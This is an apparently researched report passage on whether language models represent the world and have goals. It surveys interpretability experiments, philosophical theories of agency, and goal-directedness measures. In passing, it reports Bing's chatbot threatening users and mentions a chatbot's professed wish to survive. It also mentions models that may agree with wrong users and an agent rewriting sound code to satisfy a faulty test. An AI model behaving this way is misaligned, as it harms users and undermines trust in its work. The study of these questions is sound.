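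The smallest Qwen3 models tested always chose "a", even where "an" was correct, while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features in cases that a model had got wrong made it more likely. Couplets were harder. In the larger models, edits at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words in between did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words did.

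These results make it hard to infer planning from behaviour, since two models can both write good couplets, one by choosing the rhyme early and the other by looking back at the end. But the results are a poor guide to how far ahead the leading systems of late 2026 plan. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models, and they suggest that pretraining gives little pressure to plan because a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" as its next input. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, including its mistakes, and the leading systems have had a lot of this training.

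### Good predictions without the underlying law

Representing the causes of what one predicts can help, but a model may do well without it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. The simulation followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

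F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers then gave the model some examples of the forces on planets and trained it to predict the rest. This should have been easy for a model that already used Newton's quantities, but the predictions were poor. When software searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

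Vafa and colleagues compare the orbit model to Kepler, who predicted orbits well from geometrical patterns without knowing about gravitation. Kepler's ellipses are real regularities, and the orbit model may have learned something like them. The experiment tested only what the model carried over to a new task, which may be less than what it used to predict orbits. Still, the experiment shows that very good predictions are not enough to infer that a model has found the law that produced the data.

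They ran a similar test on Othello, with new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should give them the same answer. A transformer already trained on Othello did so 70% of the time, but a network without that training did so 71% of the time and was better at telling different boards apart. When they trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had errors but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. The models had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they had learned.

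This conflicts less with the earlier experiment than it may seem. An error of 1.7% per square is about one wrong square per board (64 × 0.017 ≈ 1.1), so even the best probe would often get a whole board slightly wrong. Li and colleagues showed that the board influences the choice of moves, which was the original task, but they did not show that the model would rely on it for anything else.

Goldstein and Levinstein report another finding that sceptics often cite, that Othello-GPT computes its moves from the board with thousands of narrow rules, each for a particular arrangement of discs, rather than a few general principles. They think this may make the system less like a mind. But the model must still represent the board to apply these rules, so the finding is much stronger evidence against an elegant grasp of Othello than against a representation of the position.

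### Five conditions for representation

Whether any of this counts as representing the world depends on what representation requires. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them.

The least demanding claim is that internal states carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Besides the Othello board, researchers have read the locations of cities and the dates of historical events from the activations of Llama 2, which learned from text alone. A critic can reply that it is easy for a network to carry information. Even the random network carried some about the Othello board, since the probe got 26% of squares wrong rather than 47%, but nobody would say that the network represented the game.

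The philosopher Jerry Fodor also required representations to have causal powers. Successful interventions are evidence of such powers, and a random network's leftover information would presumably fail this test. A critic can still object that a result for one representation may not hold for another, as the unused rhymes in Qwen3 and Llama show. Some edits also have to be unnaturally strong. To make Claude give a synonym instead of an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the "synonym" features to six times their normal level. This shows what the features can do, but it is weaker evidence of what they usually do.

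Fodor also thought that representations must interact roughly as thoughts do in ordinary reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku meets this condition in at least one case. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". But models that had learned that A is B often failed when asked what B is, and GPT-4o failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle. These failures come from older models, but a critic can reasonably say that the reasoning is patchy. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the condition can be met to different degrees, and that there may be no fact about how much resemblance to ordinary reasoning is enough.

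A map represents a region partly because distances on the paper mirror distances on the ground. On structural theories, a mental state must similarly mirror the structure of what it represents. When researchers showed GPT-3 small grids with examples of north and east, it could also label south and west, even after they rotated the grids. Given examples of reds, written as numbers, it could work out the numbers for blues. But the same structure can fit many different things, so structure alone does not determine what a state is about, as Goldstein and Levinstein accept.

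The last condition concerns where a state came from. A toad has visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because those states helped its ancestors catch flies. On teleosemantic theories, the states represent such objects because of this history. Training is also a form of selection, since it keeps the parameters that reduce error. But a critic can say that pretraining selected a model's states for predicting text, so they represent only text. The Othello models that recovered just enough of the board for the next move fit this objection well. Goldstein and Levinstein's reply to the parrot argument, that tracking the world helps a model predict text, applies here too. It seems right for Othello-GPT, whose internal board does track the discs, but researchers have to show it for each new case.

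The case that language models have some representations seems strong. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a robot vacuum may meet some of the conditions to some degree, and claim only that language models meet them to a higher degree.

### From representing to wanting

Othello-GPT also shows that a model can represent a game board without any tendency to win, since it learned from random legal moves. Li and colleagues trained another version on championship games, and its choices depended on many squares that don't affect whether a move is legal. This version's task was to predict the moves of people who were trying to win, which it could do without trying to win itself, even though its moves would look more purposeful to an opponent.

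Studies of language models that act in an environment bear more directly on the question of agency. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that probes could extract a rough map and plans of several steps from a model moving through a grid. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar grid, in which a model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before the model reasoned in writing, a probe could detect without error whether it had the key, and could locate the model to within one square 96% of the time. The model still made many bad moves. In three cases the researchers describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

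To measure this, they estimated from the model's moves how much it valued each position, then calculated how far each move fell short of the best one given what the probes read. When the model reasoned before moving, the average shortfall fell from 0.47 to 0.27, although its position became harder to read from its activations. Its moves became more consistent with its apparent beliefs and preferences, but it did not represent its position more clearly. However, the estimated values predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, with four moves to choose from, so some of the shortfall may come from a bad estimate of what the model valued, if it valued anything.

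Some internal states look more like motives than an internal map does. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has representations related to emotions that shape its behaviour. A state that affects behaviour as frustration does would have some of the features of a motive. But the model could be using the concept of frustration as a novelist does, to write a frustrated character without being frustrated.

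Researchers could test whether the coding agent has a state that works as a desire for the tests to pass by editing a candidate state and checking whether the agent then pursues a different result. Claude's "rabbit" features are closer to such a state than the Othello board is, because they represent an outcome and shape the steps towards it. But the rabbit plan is complete within a dozen words, while a debugging session can take hundreds of steps.

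## What a system needs in order to have goals

Whether the coding agent needs an internal state that works as a desire depends on what having a goal requires. Some philosophers think the right pattern of behaviour is enough. Others also require particular internal states, and the strictest accounts add that the system must have its own history, a body that can fall apart, or the ability to answer for its actions.

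### Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationism sets the weakest requirements for having goals. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Its best-known defenders, Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, defend it on the grounds that we attribute beliefs and desires to one another to explain and predict what people do, without looking inside anyone's head. If a neighbour stands at a locked door searching her pockets, we conclude that she wants to get in and thinks she has her key.

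Neither a belief nor a desire explains an action on its own. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines each in terms of the other. On his account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true.

Interpretationism requires neither consciousness nor intelligence, and Lederman and Mahowald accept that very simple creatures may have beliefs and desires on this view. This raises the worry that it lets in too much, but attributing beliefs and desires has to explain the behavior well. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C adds nothing to the fact that a strip of metal bends as it cools and closes a switch. Nobody can predict the coding agent's next command by working through billions of parameters,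 but we can predict it quite well by saying that the agent wants the tests to pass and now thinks the bug is in the other file.

The observer who talks of pattern matching has a rival explanation, that the agent writes whatever would come next in a record of someone debugging a program. This also predicts a lot, but it still relies on a goal, which it attributes to an imaginary programmer. To work out what would come next, we have to ask what that programmer wants and has found out so far. Suppose a user wants exactly one test to fail, to check an alarm. Few debugging records contain anything like this, and we can predict the agent's commands only by thinking about what someone with that odd aim would do.

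Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They reach this conclusion through a puzzle about names. Some researchers regard language models as a cultural technology, like printing presses, that passes on content without creating any. Lederman and Mahowald think this view can explain how most new text gets its meaning, since the text may inherit it from things people wrote. The view has more trouble explaining a new name that a model makes up for a new thing, because there is no earlier use to inherit from. An intention by the model to name that thing would explain what the name refers to. This makes it convenient to attribute intentions to the model, though a critic could say that the name gets its reference from the readers who adopt it.

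Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that a language model does too little to have goals because it only produces text. They reply that some models control robots (Google's PaLM-E can identify and fetch a bag of crisps from a counter), and that a person who could act only by typing would still want things. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents do much more than this, since they divide a task into parts, often write out a plan, and try another approach when a step fails.

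Still, Goldstein and Levinstein see several obstacles. The agent's goal comes from the user's prompt, each session usually starts from nothing, and the agent's tendencies come from pretraining, post-training, and the developer's and user's instructions, with no settled ranking among them. An interpretationist asks only whether a goal explains the behaviour, so it should not matter that the goal came from the user. But the lack of a ranking should worry an interpretationist, because a mix of tendencies may not add up to any goal.

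They think the most serious threat is instability. If a slight rewording of the prompt makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as trying different means to the same end. They sketch two replies. Perhaps every conversation produces a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. Or perhaps one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variety, and some of the outputs are lies. The second reply risks fitting any behaviour, since almost any answer might please somebody. It helps only if it makes a definite prediction, such as that the model will agree with users who are wrong.

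A model can also state a preference without having a desire in Stalnaker's sense. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports an experiment in which the quality of models' work changed when the prompt urged them to make an effort, gave them a role or hinted that the task was harmful. The quality did not change when good work would have brought about outcomes that the same models had said they preferred.

For these reasons, Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act, though they are confident that the models represent the world.

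### Goals as states inside the system

Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table. It would behave as if it had beliefs and desires, but many people feel that it has none. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske can explain why, because they hold that having a goal requires an internal state that represents the result and plays the right part in producing behaviour.

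Goldstein and Levinstein expect this account to be easier to apply to language models than interpretationism, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. But they point out that instability matters here too. If a representation guides behaviour under one prompt but not under a slightly different one, it is doubtful that it counts as a belief or desire. To have beliefs, a model may also need to mark claims internally as true or false and use those marks in deciding what to write. Some researchers have reported finding such marks with probes, but Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued elsewhere that the studies are flawed.

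The philosopher Grace Helton argues that anyone who holds a belief must be able to change it in response to strong evidence. This raises another objection, because a model's parameters stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the model still adjusts to its prompt. It predicts Marie Curie's nationality better when the prompt gives those of Einstein and Gandhi, and one study found that GPT-2 used examples much as an ideal statistical reasoner would. The coding agent also stops editing a file after reading that its repair there did not work. These adjustments last only while the text is in the prompt, so on this reply the temporary activations may be beliefs even if the fixed parameters are not.

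The agents in *AI Wellbeing*, which keep their beliefs, desires and plans in files, seem to meet Fodor's conditions almost by design. Fodor held that people think in an inner "language of thought", and *AI Wellbeing* observes that these agents have one too, which is English. It also considers functionalism, the family of theories that define a mental state by the role it plays. The agents qualify as having desires if common sense defines that role, because it treats desires as states that combine with beliefs to cause action. They may not qualify if the role is defined by the scientific psychology of human beings, since they are built so differently from people.

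A "desires" file doesn't show that its contents guide the agent, because a model can read the file and then write a plan that ignores it. Researchers can check whether the file has an effect by changing only the desire in it and seeing whether the agent starts working towards something different. This is much easier than editing activations.

### An argument that starts from conversation

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think it is a mistake to start from theories of the mind at all. They argue roughly as follows:

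1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If someone asks it for the capital of France, it tells them that it is Paris.
2. Anything that answers a question performs a speech act, and speech acts are actions.
3. Anything that acts has intentions, which set the goal of the action.
4. Anything that has intentions has the goal of realising them.

Similar links lead from reliable answers to knowledge, and from knowledge to belief. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis. They set consciousness aside. They claim only that the links are reasonable inferences, not that they hold by definition. We make the same kind of inference when we see someone act and infer that the person meant to do something.

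They defend this starting point on the grounds that we learn about people the same way. We can know that a neighbour can talk about Paris without probing her neurons or settling on a theory of reference. Odd mistakes are also weak evidence against a mind. If a child refuses to answer a question and bursts into tears because an imaginary friend said so, we don't conclude that the child has no desires.

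Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, object that users have been wrong about this before, as when people in the 1960s attributed understanding to ELIZA, a chatbot that relied on simple tricks. Cappelen and Dever reply that the impression soon wears off with ELIZA but not with today's models. But Freire and colleagues point out that models can become less accurate over a long conversation, and add that a consistent model might only make the illusion stronger.

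The weak point of the argument seems to be the word "answers". A pocket calculator also answers questions, but without intending to. The later steps require answering on purpose, and whether ChatGPT does anything on purpose is the matter in dispute. Cappelen and Dever spend a chapter arguing that users who say "it understood me" mean it literally and aren't pretending. They may well be right about that, but people can mean a claim literally and still be wrong, as they were when they said that the sun goes round the earth.

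### The network, the character or the running agent

So far this report has used "the model" to mean several things. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) reserves the term for the bare network, which models how words are distributed in human language and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. Shanahan thinks it is reasonable to say that such a network encodes knowledge, but misleading to say that it has beliefs, because it is completely passive. A file of parameters on a disk is also a poor candidate for having goals.

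The character that the model plays is a better candidate for having goals. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe how this character arises. Before the conversation, a developer adds text that the user never sees, which describes a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue for the model to continue. The conversation can then change the character, and the training data contain many others for the model to play. On this account, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was playing characters familiar from fiction when it threatened users and declared its love for them in February 2023.

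Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser who has not settled on a part. In their example, a person playing twenty questions thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot instead gives answers that fit its earlier ones and, when the user gives up, names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object, because it had not chosen one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the model similarly keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on.

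They argue that a character can at least appear to have beliefs and goals, but that the simulator (the model plus the software that samples from it) has none, "not even simulated versions". They reject the idea that a clever prompt can expose the network's real self with its own agenda, because it is "role-play all the way down".

Their account focuses on models that have only been pretrained. Post-training makes one role far more likely than the rest. They also note that a system can easily stick to one object in twenty questions by writing it down where the user can't see it. The coding agent does something similar when it writes a plan into its transcript and then follows it.

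*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game in which a human player, Roberta, plays a Ruthless Queen. By interpretationist standards, the paper argues, the Queen has many of the hallmarks of a mind, because her fellow player can predict her efficiently only by thinking about what she believes and wants. Roberta also has desires of her own, such as keeping the game going and enjoying herself. If Shanahan and colleagues are right, a language model can produce a character like the Queen, but there is no player behind the character with desires of her own.

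This picture is harder to defend once the character has tools. If an actor playing a poisoner puts real poison in a cup, the role doesn't make the victim any safer. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role play has effects in the world, for instance through email, the distinction between playing at acting for oneself and really doing so is "a little moot". Roberta will also stop the game when someone gets hurt, because she cares about things outside it, whereas a system with nobody behind the role will stop only if stopping is part of the role.

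*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) also treats a simple chatbot's professed wish to survive as "mere" role play. It adds that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory could reduce the difference between role-playing desires and having them. If so, we should examine the whole system as it runs.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that when we use a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. Chalmers calls these entities "quasi-agents" with "quasi-desires", terms that let us describe their behaviour without first deciding whether the desires are real.

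If two copies of a model play chess against each other, we can say that each running agent wants its own side to win, but we can't sensibly say that the network wants both sides to win. Attributing goals to the running agents also removes part of the problem of instability, because differences between conversations no longer count against an agent, although sudden shifts within one still do. But it makes the goals fragile, because an agent may lose a goal when the harness shortens a long transcript and leaves out the instruction that set it.

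In the debugging case, the running agent seems the best candidate for having the goal, since it reads the error, edits the file and tries again. The imaginary programmer from the rival explanation is then a role the agent plays as it edits real files.

### A history and norms of one's own

Stricter accounts address what makes a goal the system's own. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) say that some things are "up to" an agent. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. Nothing is up to a Mars rover in this sense, because people decided that it would explore and how it would do so.

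Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require that an agent's actions and goals always depend on three things: what that individual agent has learned and achieved, the ways it can act, and its surroundings. Its actions must in turn change these three things. They deliberately don't require life or consciousness, so that a machine could qualify. In 2024 they judged that language models did not qualify yet, but thought that a system with a memory of its experiences and tools for doing research might.

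This verdict depends on how the system is built, so it could change. A chatbot that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones fails the test. An agent that keeps notes for months, and acts differently because of them, comes closer. Two copies of such an agent working in different firms would develop different methods for the same job because of what had happened to each. It is less clear that they would also develop different goals.

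Barandiaran and Almendros set a stricter standard, based on theories that explain the mind by the activity of a living body. They require a system to produce itself (individuality), have norms of its own (normativity) and be the source of its interactions with the environment (interactional asymmetry). A bacterium, their example, meets all three conditions. In their view, a language model fails the first two and partly fails the third.

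Without individuality, there is no one for whom things could go well or badly. A system without its own norms can succeed only by someone else's standard. If it lacks the asymmetry, its surroundings move it more than it moves itself, like a leaf in the wind. Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", a library that talks. On their account, it can carry out tasks that have the structure of a purpose without having a purpose itself. In the debugging case, that structure would come from the user's request and the tests somebody wrote.

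They don't mean this as a dismissal. They criticise people who call language models stupid machines, saying that these people overlook both the risks and the uses. They also think that a person working closely with a model can form intentions in a new way that goes beyond using a tool.

Their claim that a language model's activity does not even directly affect it fits a model in use better than a model in training. While the coding agent works, its activity does not change its parameters. In reinforcement learning, though, the network's own attempts determine how its parameters change, so its activity helps shape it. Still, an outside program makes those changes, and the network's activity does not keep it in existence the way a bacterium's activity keeps the bacterium alive.

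The usual reply to the condition on norms is that people inherit their goals too. Cappelen and Dever develop this reply from two familiar ways a thing can have an aim. A heart has the aim of circulating blood because hearts that did so helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. An orange juicer has the aim of extracting juice because its designer intended it to. ChatGPT fits neither case well, since it has no ancestors and no engineer chose its parameters one by one. But its training, like evolution, keeps what scores well and discards what scores badly. Cappelen and Dever argue that it would be "unacceptably anthropocentric" to accept that evolution can create aims but deny that training can.

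They are probably right that training can give a network functions. But having a function isn't enough for having a goal, because the heart has an aim in their sense and wants nothing. The reply also doesn't fully answer Barandiaran and Almendros, who derive the bacterium's norms from its present need for energy, not from its ancestry. It does refute the simpler claim that a goal from outside can never be one's own. For example, someone who took over a parent's wish to keep the family shop open can come to want that as much as people want anything else.

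Another reply is that a system might get norms by learning from the results of what it does. Chai and Railton say that people still set most goals of current AI systems, but that the idea of agency doesn't require this. Animals revise their goals as well as their means, which helps them cope when circumstances change. Their example of learning through action is AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess by playing against itself. It learned which positions are valuable without human games to copy, and made moves that nobody had taught it.

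AlphaZero learned its standards from its own play rather than from people, but they are all standards for how to win, and the aim of winning came with the rules. For a system to develop its own aim this way, some outcomes would have to matter to it apart from the score its designers chose. An agent that had to earn money for its computing time, and stopped running when it failed, would come closer to this, although someone would still have set up the arrangement.

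Goals also probably don't need to be so closely connected with survival. People pursue many aims that do nothing to keep them alive, and a few that kill them. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that only a living being could have acquired such aims. Even if that is true of every agent we have known so far, it need not be true of every possible agent.

### Choosing a plan and questioning it

In Keshet's argument about blame, an agent can commit itself to what it does only if it has thoughts that mean something to it, which Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality, and can also take an action as its own. The two together make up the only kind of free will that responsibility needs, and Keshet argues that language models have neither.

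The difference is supposed to become visible when something goes wrong. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none has made a mistake, while a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty. Someone who breaks a promise can recognise this and either own up to it or disown it. Keshet finds no unified point of view from which a language model could endorse or disown what it writes, and concludes that sampling text does not amount to choosing it.

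Keshet's argument depends most on the claim that models lack meaning and ownership, which Keshet supports mainly by describing how models work. Keshet says that training teaches them statistical regularities in language rather than truth, and that they do not sample during training. That describes pretraining but not reinforcement learning, in which models learn from attempts they have sampled. Inferring what a finished system lacks from its training objective is also very close to the redescription fallacy. Keshet cites studies in which models that take in images rely too heavily on text and describe things that are not in the picture. This is evidence that these models have poor contact with the world, but not that they have none.

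Having a goal does not require responsibility. A dog that scratches at the door wants to go out, though it has not committed itself to anything in Keshet's sense. Even if Keshet is right that the coding agent never chooses, the agent might still want the tests to pass in the interpretationist sense.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) call language models "plot extenders". In their view, a model does more than predict the next word, because it continues a meaningful story that its context has already started, but it can do so only from within that story. When people keep meeting unexpected failures, they can ask whether the plan itself makes sense, and by working this out they make the plan their own. Language models, they argue, cannot experience a plot as having become absurd, and so cannot take responsibility for it.

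Archer and Suhendra admit that people often follow inherited plans without thinking, but say that people, unlike models, can stop. However, after ten failures a coding agent might write that the test contradicts the specification and ask which is right. They could reply that the agent was only continuing a story about a careful programmer, but one could say the same of a human programmer who learned from colleagues when to stop and ask. If no behaviour would count as questioning the plan, their claim is about experience and depends on whether models are conscious.

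Archer and Suhendra also deny that a body, tools or learning from outcomes would be enough to give a system goals, because a system could have all of these and still treat every setback as an obstacle to the same plan. This accurately describes an agent that rewrites sound code fifty times to satisfy a faulty test. But the failing comes in degrees, and researchers could measure it by giving agents tasks that no longer serve a purpose and counting how often they notice.

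A system could also have a plan without being able to question it. An official who carries out orders for forty years without asking what they are for is still pursuing goals. So Archer and Suhendra need a further argument for their claim that the idea of rogue AI is a contradiction.

The table lists the accounts roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Account | What it requires | Verdict on language models | Best reply or open problem |
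|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism (Dennett, Davidson) | Beliefs and desires explain the behaviour well | Lederman and Mahowald: some evidence in favour; Goldstein and Levinstein: open | Behaviour may change too much with the prompt, unless each conversation is a separate agent |
| Representationalism (Fodor, Dretske) | Internal states represent a result and help to bring it about | Goldstein and Levinstein: representation well supported, role in action open | Researchers can look inside and edit the states |
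| Argument from conversation | Answering questions, which implies action, intention and goals | Cappelen and Dever: full agents | "Answering" may not mean doing something on purpose |
| Role play | A system with goals behind the part it plays | Shanahan and colleagues: characters appear to have goals, the simulator has none | A character with tools has real effects |
| Dependence on one's own history | Experience shapes actions and goals, and actions shape later experience | Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil: not agents as of 2024 | Lasting memory may change the verdict |
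| Autonomy | Individuality, norms of one's own, interactional asymmetry | Barandiaran and Almendros: fail the first two, partly fail the third | People inherit goals too; learning from outcomes supplies standards for means, less clearly for ends |
| Commitment | Thoughts that mean something to the thinker; actions taken as one's own | Keshet: not responsible | A dog has goals without responsibility |
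| Questioning the plan | Stepping back when the world makes a plan absurd | Archer and Suhendra: unable to | People often fail to do this and still have goals |

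## How goal-directedness is measured and whether preferences stay the same

Several of these accounts treat having a goal as a matter of degree, and researchers have tried to measure that degree. How often a system succeeds depends on its ability as well as on how strongly it pursues the goal, so the obvious measure, success rate, mixes the two. A coding agent may leave a bug unfixed because it can't work out the cause, or because it stopped after one look at the code when it could have found the cause. A chess novice who thinks hard about every move and loses to a champion may be trying to win as much as the champion is.

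Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what a model achieves with what it could achieve. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has to reach a given goal:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

Here R is the model's actual score on a task (its "return"), R₀ is the score from random choices, R* is the score the model would get if it fully used its abilities, and E stands for the average.

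Suppose a model's task is to build a tall tower (the numbers here are invented). Random choices give 15.0 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 16.0 cm, and the model builds 15.7 cm. Its goal-directedness is (15.7 − 15.0) / (16.0 − 15.0) = 0.7. A less able model that can build at most 15.5 cm, and does, scores 1 even though its tower is shorter. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

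### Models that measured too little

Nobody can observe R* directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure the blocks, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for a single reading and 0.2 cm for the average of 16 readings (0.8 / √16). The researchers told the model in the prompt that it could measure repeatedly.

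In a separate test, the same model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated a system that made errors of the same size and built each tower from the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. They simulated 10,000 towers and used the towers' average height as their estimate of R*.

Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the harder versions, the model had to build the towers step by step while the software replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

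In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running each one 30 times on each task for each number of blocks. Most scored below 1, the score for full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1.

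The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not only the task. The score also shifted somewhat with the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse, but even with encouragement a large part of the gap remained.

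A low score may reflect competing goals rather than weak goal-directedness in general. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model that measures only once may then be giving up some of the tower's height to keep its answer short. The formula measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt.

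These models are also long out of date. The researchers tried some reasoning models but excluded them because they kept inventing the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

### A key that opens nothing

Another way to test for a goal is to put something in the model's way that looks like a goal but is useless. Arghal and colleagues did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the study whose probes recovered a rough map from a model's activations. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, saw a whole maze drawn in text and had to reach a goal square, moving one square at a time.

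In ordinary mazes, the model chose the best move less often as the mazes got larger and had more walls. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. A system that had only learned to head for the bottom right would have done worse on some of these versions.

The researchers then added keys. In one maze, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door, and it reached the goal in all 100 runs. In another, they removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still reached the goal in 99% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

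Someone who credits the model with a goal will say it fetched the first key because the door was in the way. A sceptic will answer that players in games pick up keys, and the model continued the pattern. Both explanations fit the maze with the door, but they lead to different predictions for the maze without one. A system that fetches keys only to open doors should leave the key alone, while one that continues the pattern from games should take it. The model left the key in 83 of 100 runs and took it in 17.

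So each explanation seems to be partly right. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt was competing with an association between keys and progress that the model had learned in training. People have similar habits. Someone going to the beach on a Saturday might drive towards the office out of habit, but they still want to get to the beach. The result does count against the simple view that the prompt sets a goal and everything else the model does is a means to it.

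The researchers also used the probes to test whether the model made mistakes because it pursued the goal weakly or because it had a wrong idea of the maze. They worked out the best moves on the map the probes had recovered and compared them with the model's moves. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map. A model that moves the wrong way because it is mistaken about where the goal is may still be pursuing the goal as well as it can.

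However, in an open maze two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so even a badly wrong map would make many bad moves look sensible. The model's moves also matched the real maze better than they matched the map (about 87% against 82.5%). The researchers attribute this to forcing the probes to choose a single square each for the model and the goal, when the model's own representation was blurred. Editing the activations changed the moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once, so it is still unclear whether the model uses the map that the probes read to choose its moves.

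### Goals as predictions

Both studies gave the model a goal and checked how well the model pursued it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that an observer can also use for goals nobody has stated. Starting from Dennett's interpretationism, it measures how much attributing a goal to a system helps us predict what the system does.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or the right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that the mouse moves at random gives each direction a probability of one half. An observer who assumes that it wants the cheese, but is not perfectly reliable, can predict better. The measure is the average improvement, in logarithms:

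MEG = max_β E[log π_β(d) − log(1/n)]

Here d is what the mouse did, n is the number of options, and π_β(d) is the probability of d for a mouse that wants the cheese and has competence β. At β = 0 it moves at random, and at very high β it almost always makes the best move. The observer uses whichever β predicts best, so a clumsy mouse can still count as having a goal. For the mouse in the example, the best prediction is an 80% chance that it goes to the cheese, which gives 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that ignores it scores 0.

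A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign in such cases. The score also grows with the number of decisions, so a long debugging session can supply far more evidence of a goal than a single move.

Everitt also worked on this measure, but he and his colleagues later objected that such measures don't separate goals from ability. If the mouse has a poor sense of smell, it will score low however much it wants the cheese.

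Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their counterexamples are easy to answer, such as a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero here, as it does for any goal the system cannot affect. Zero seems acceptable if we read it as "no evidence of a goal" rather than "no goal".

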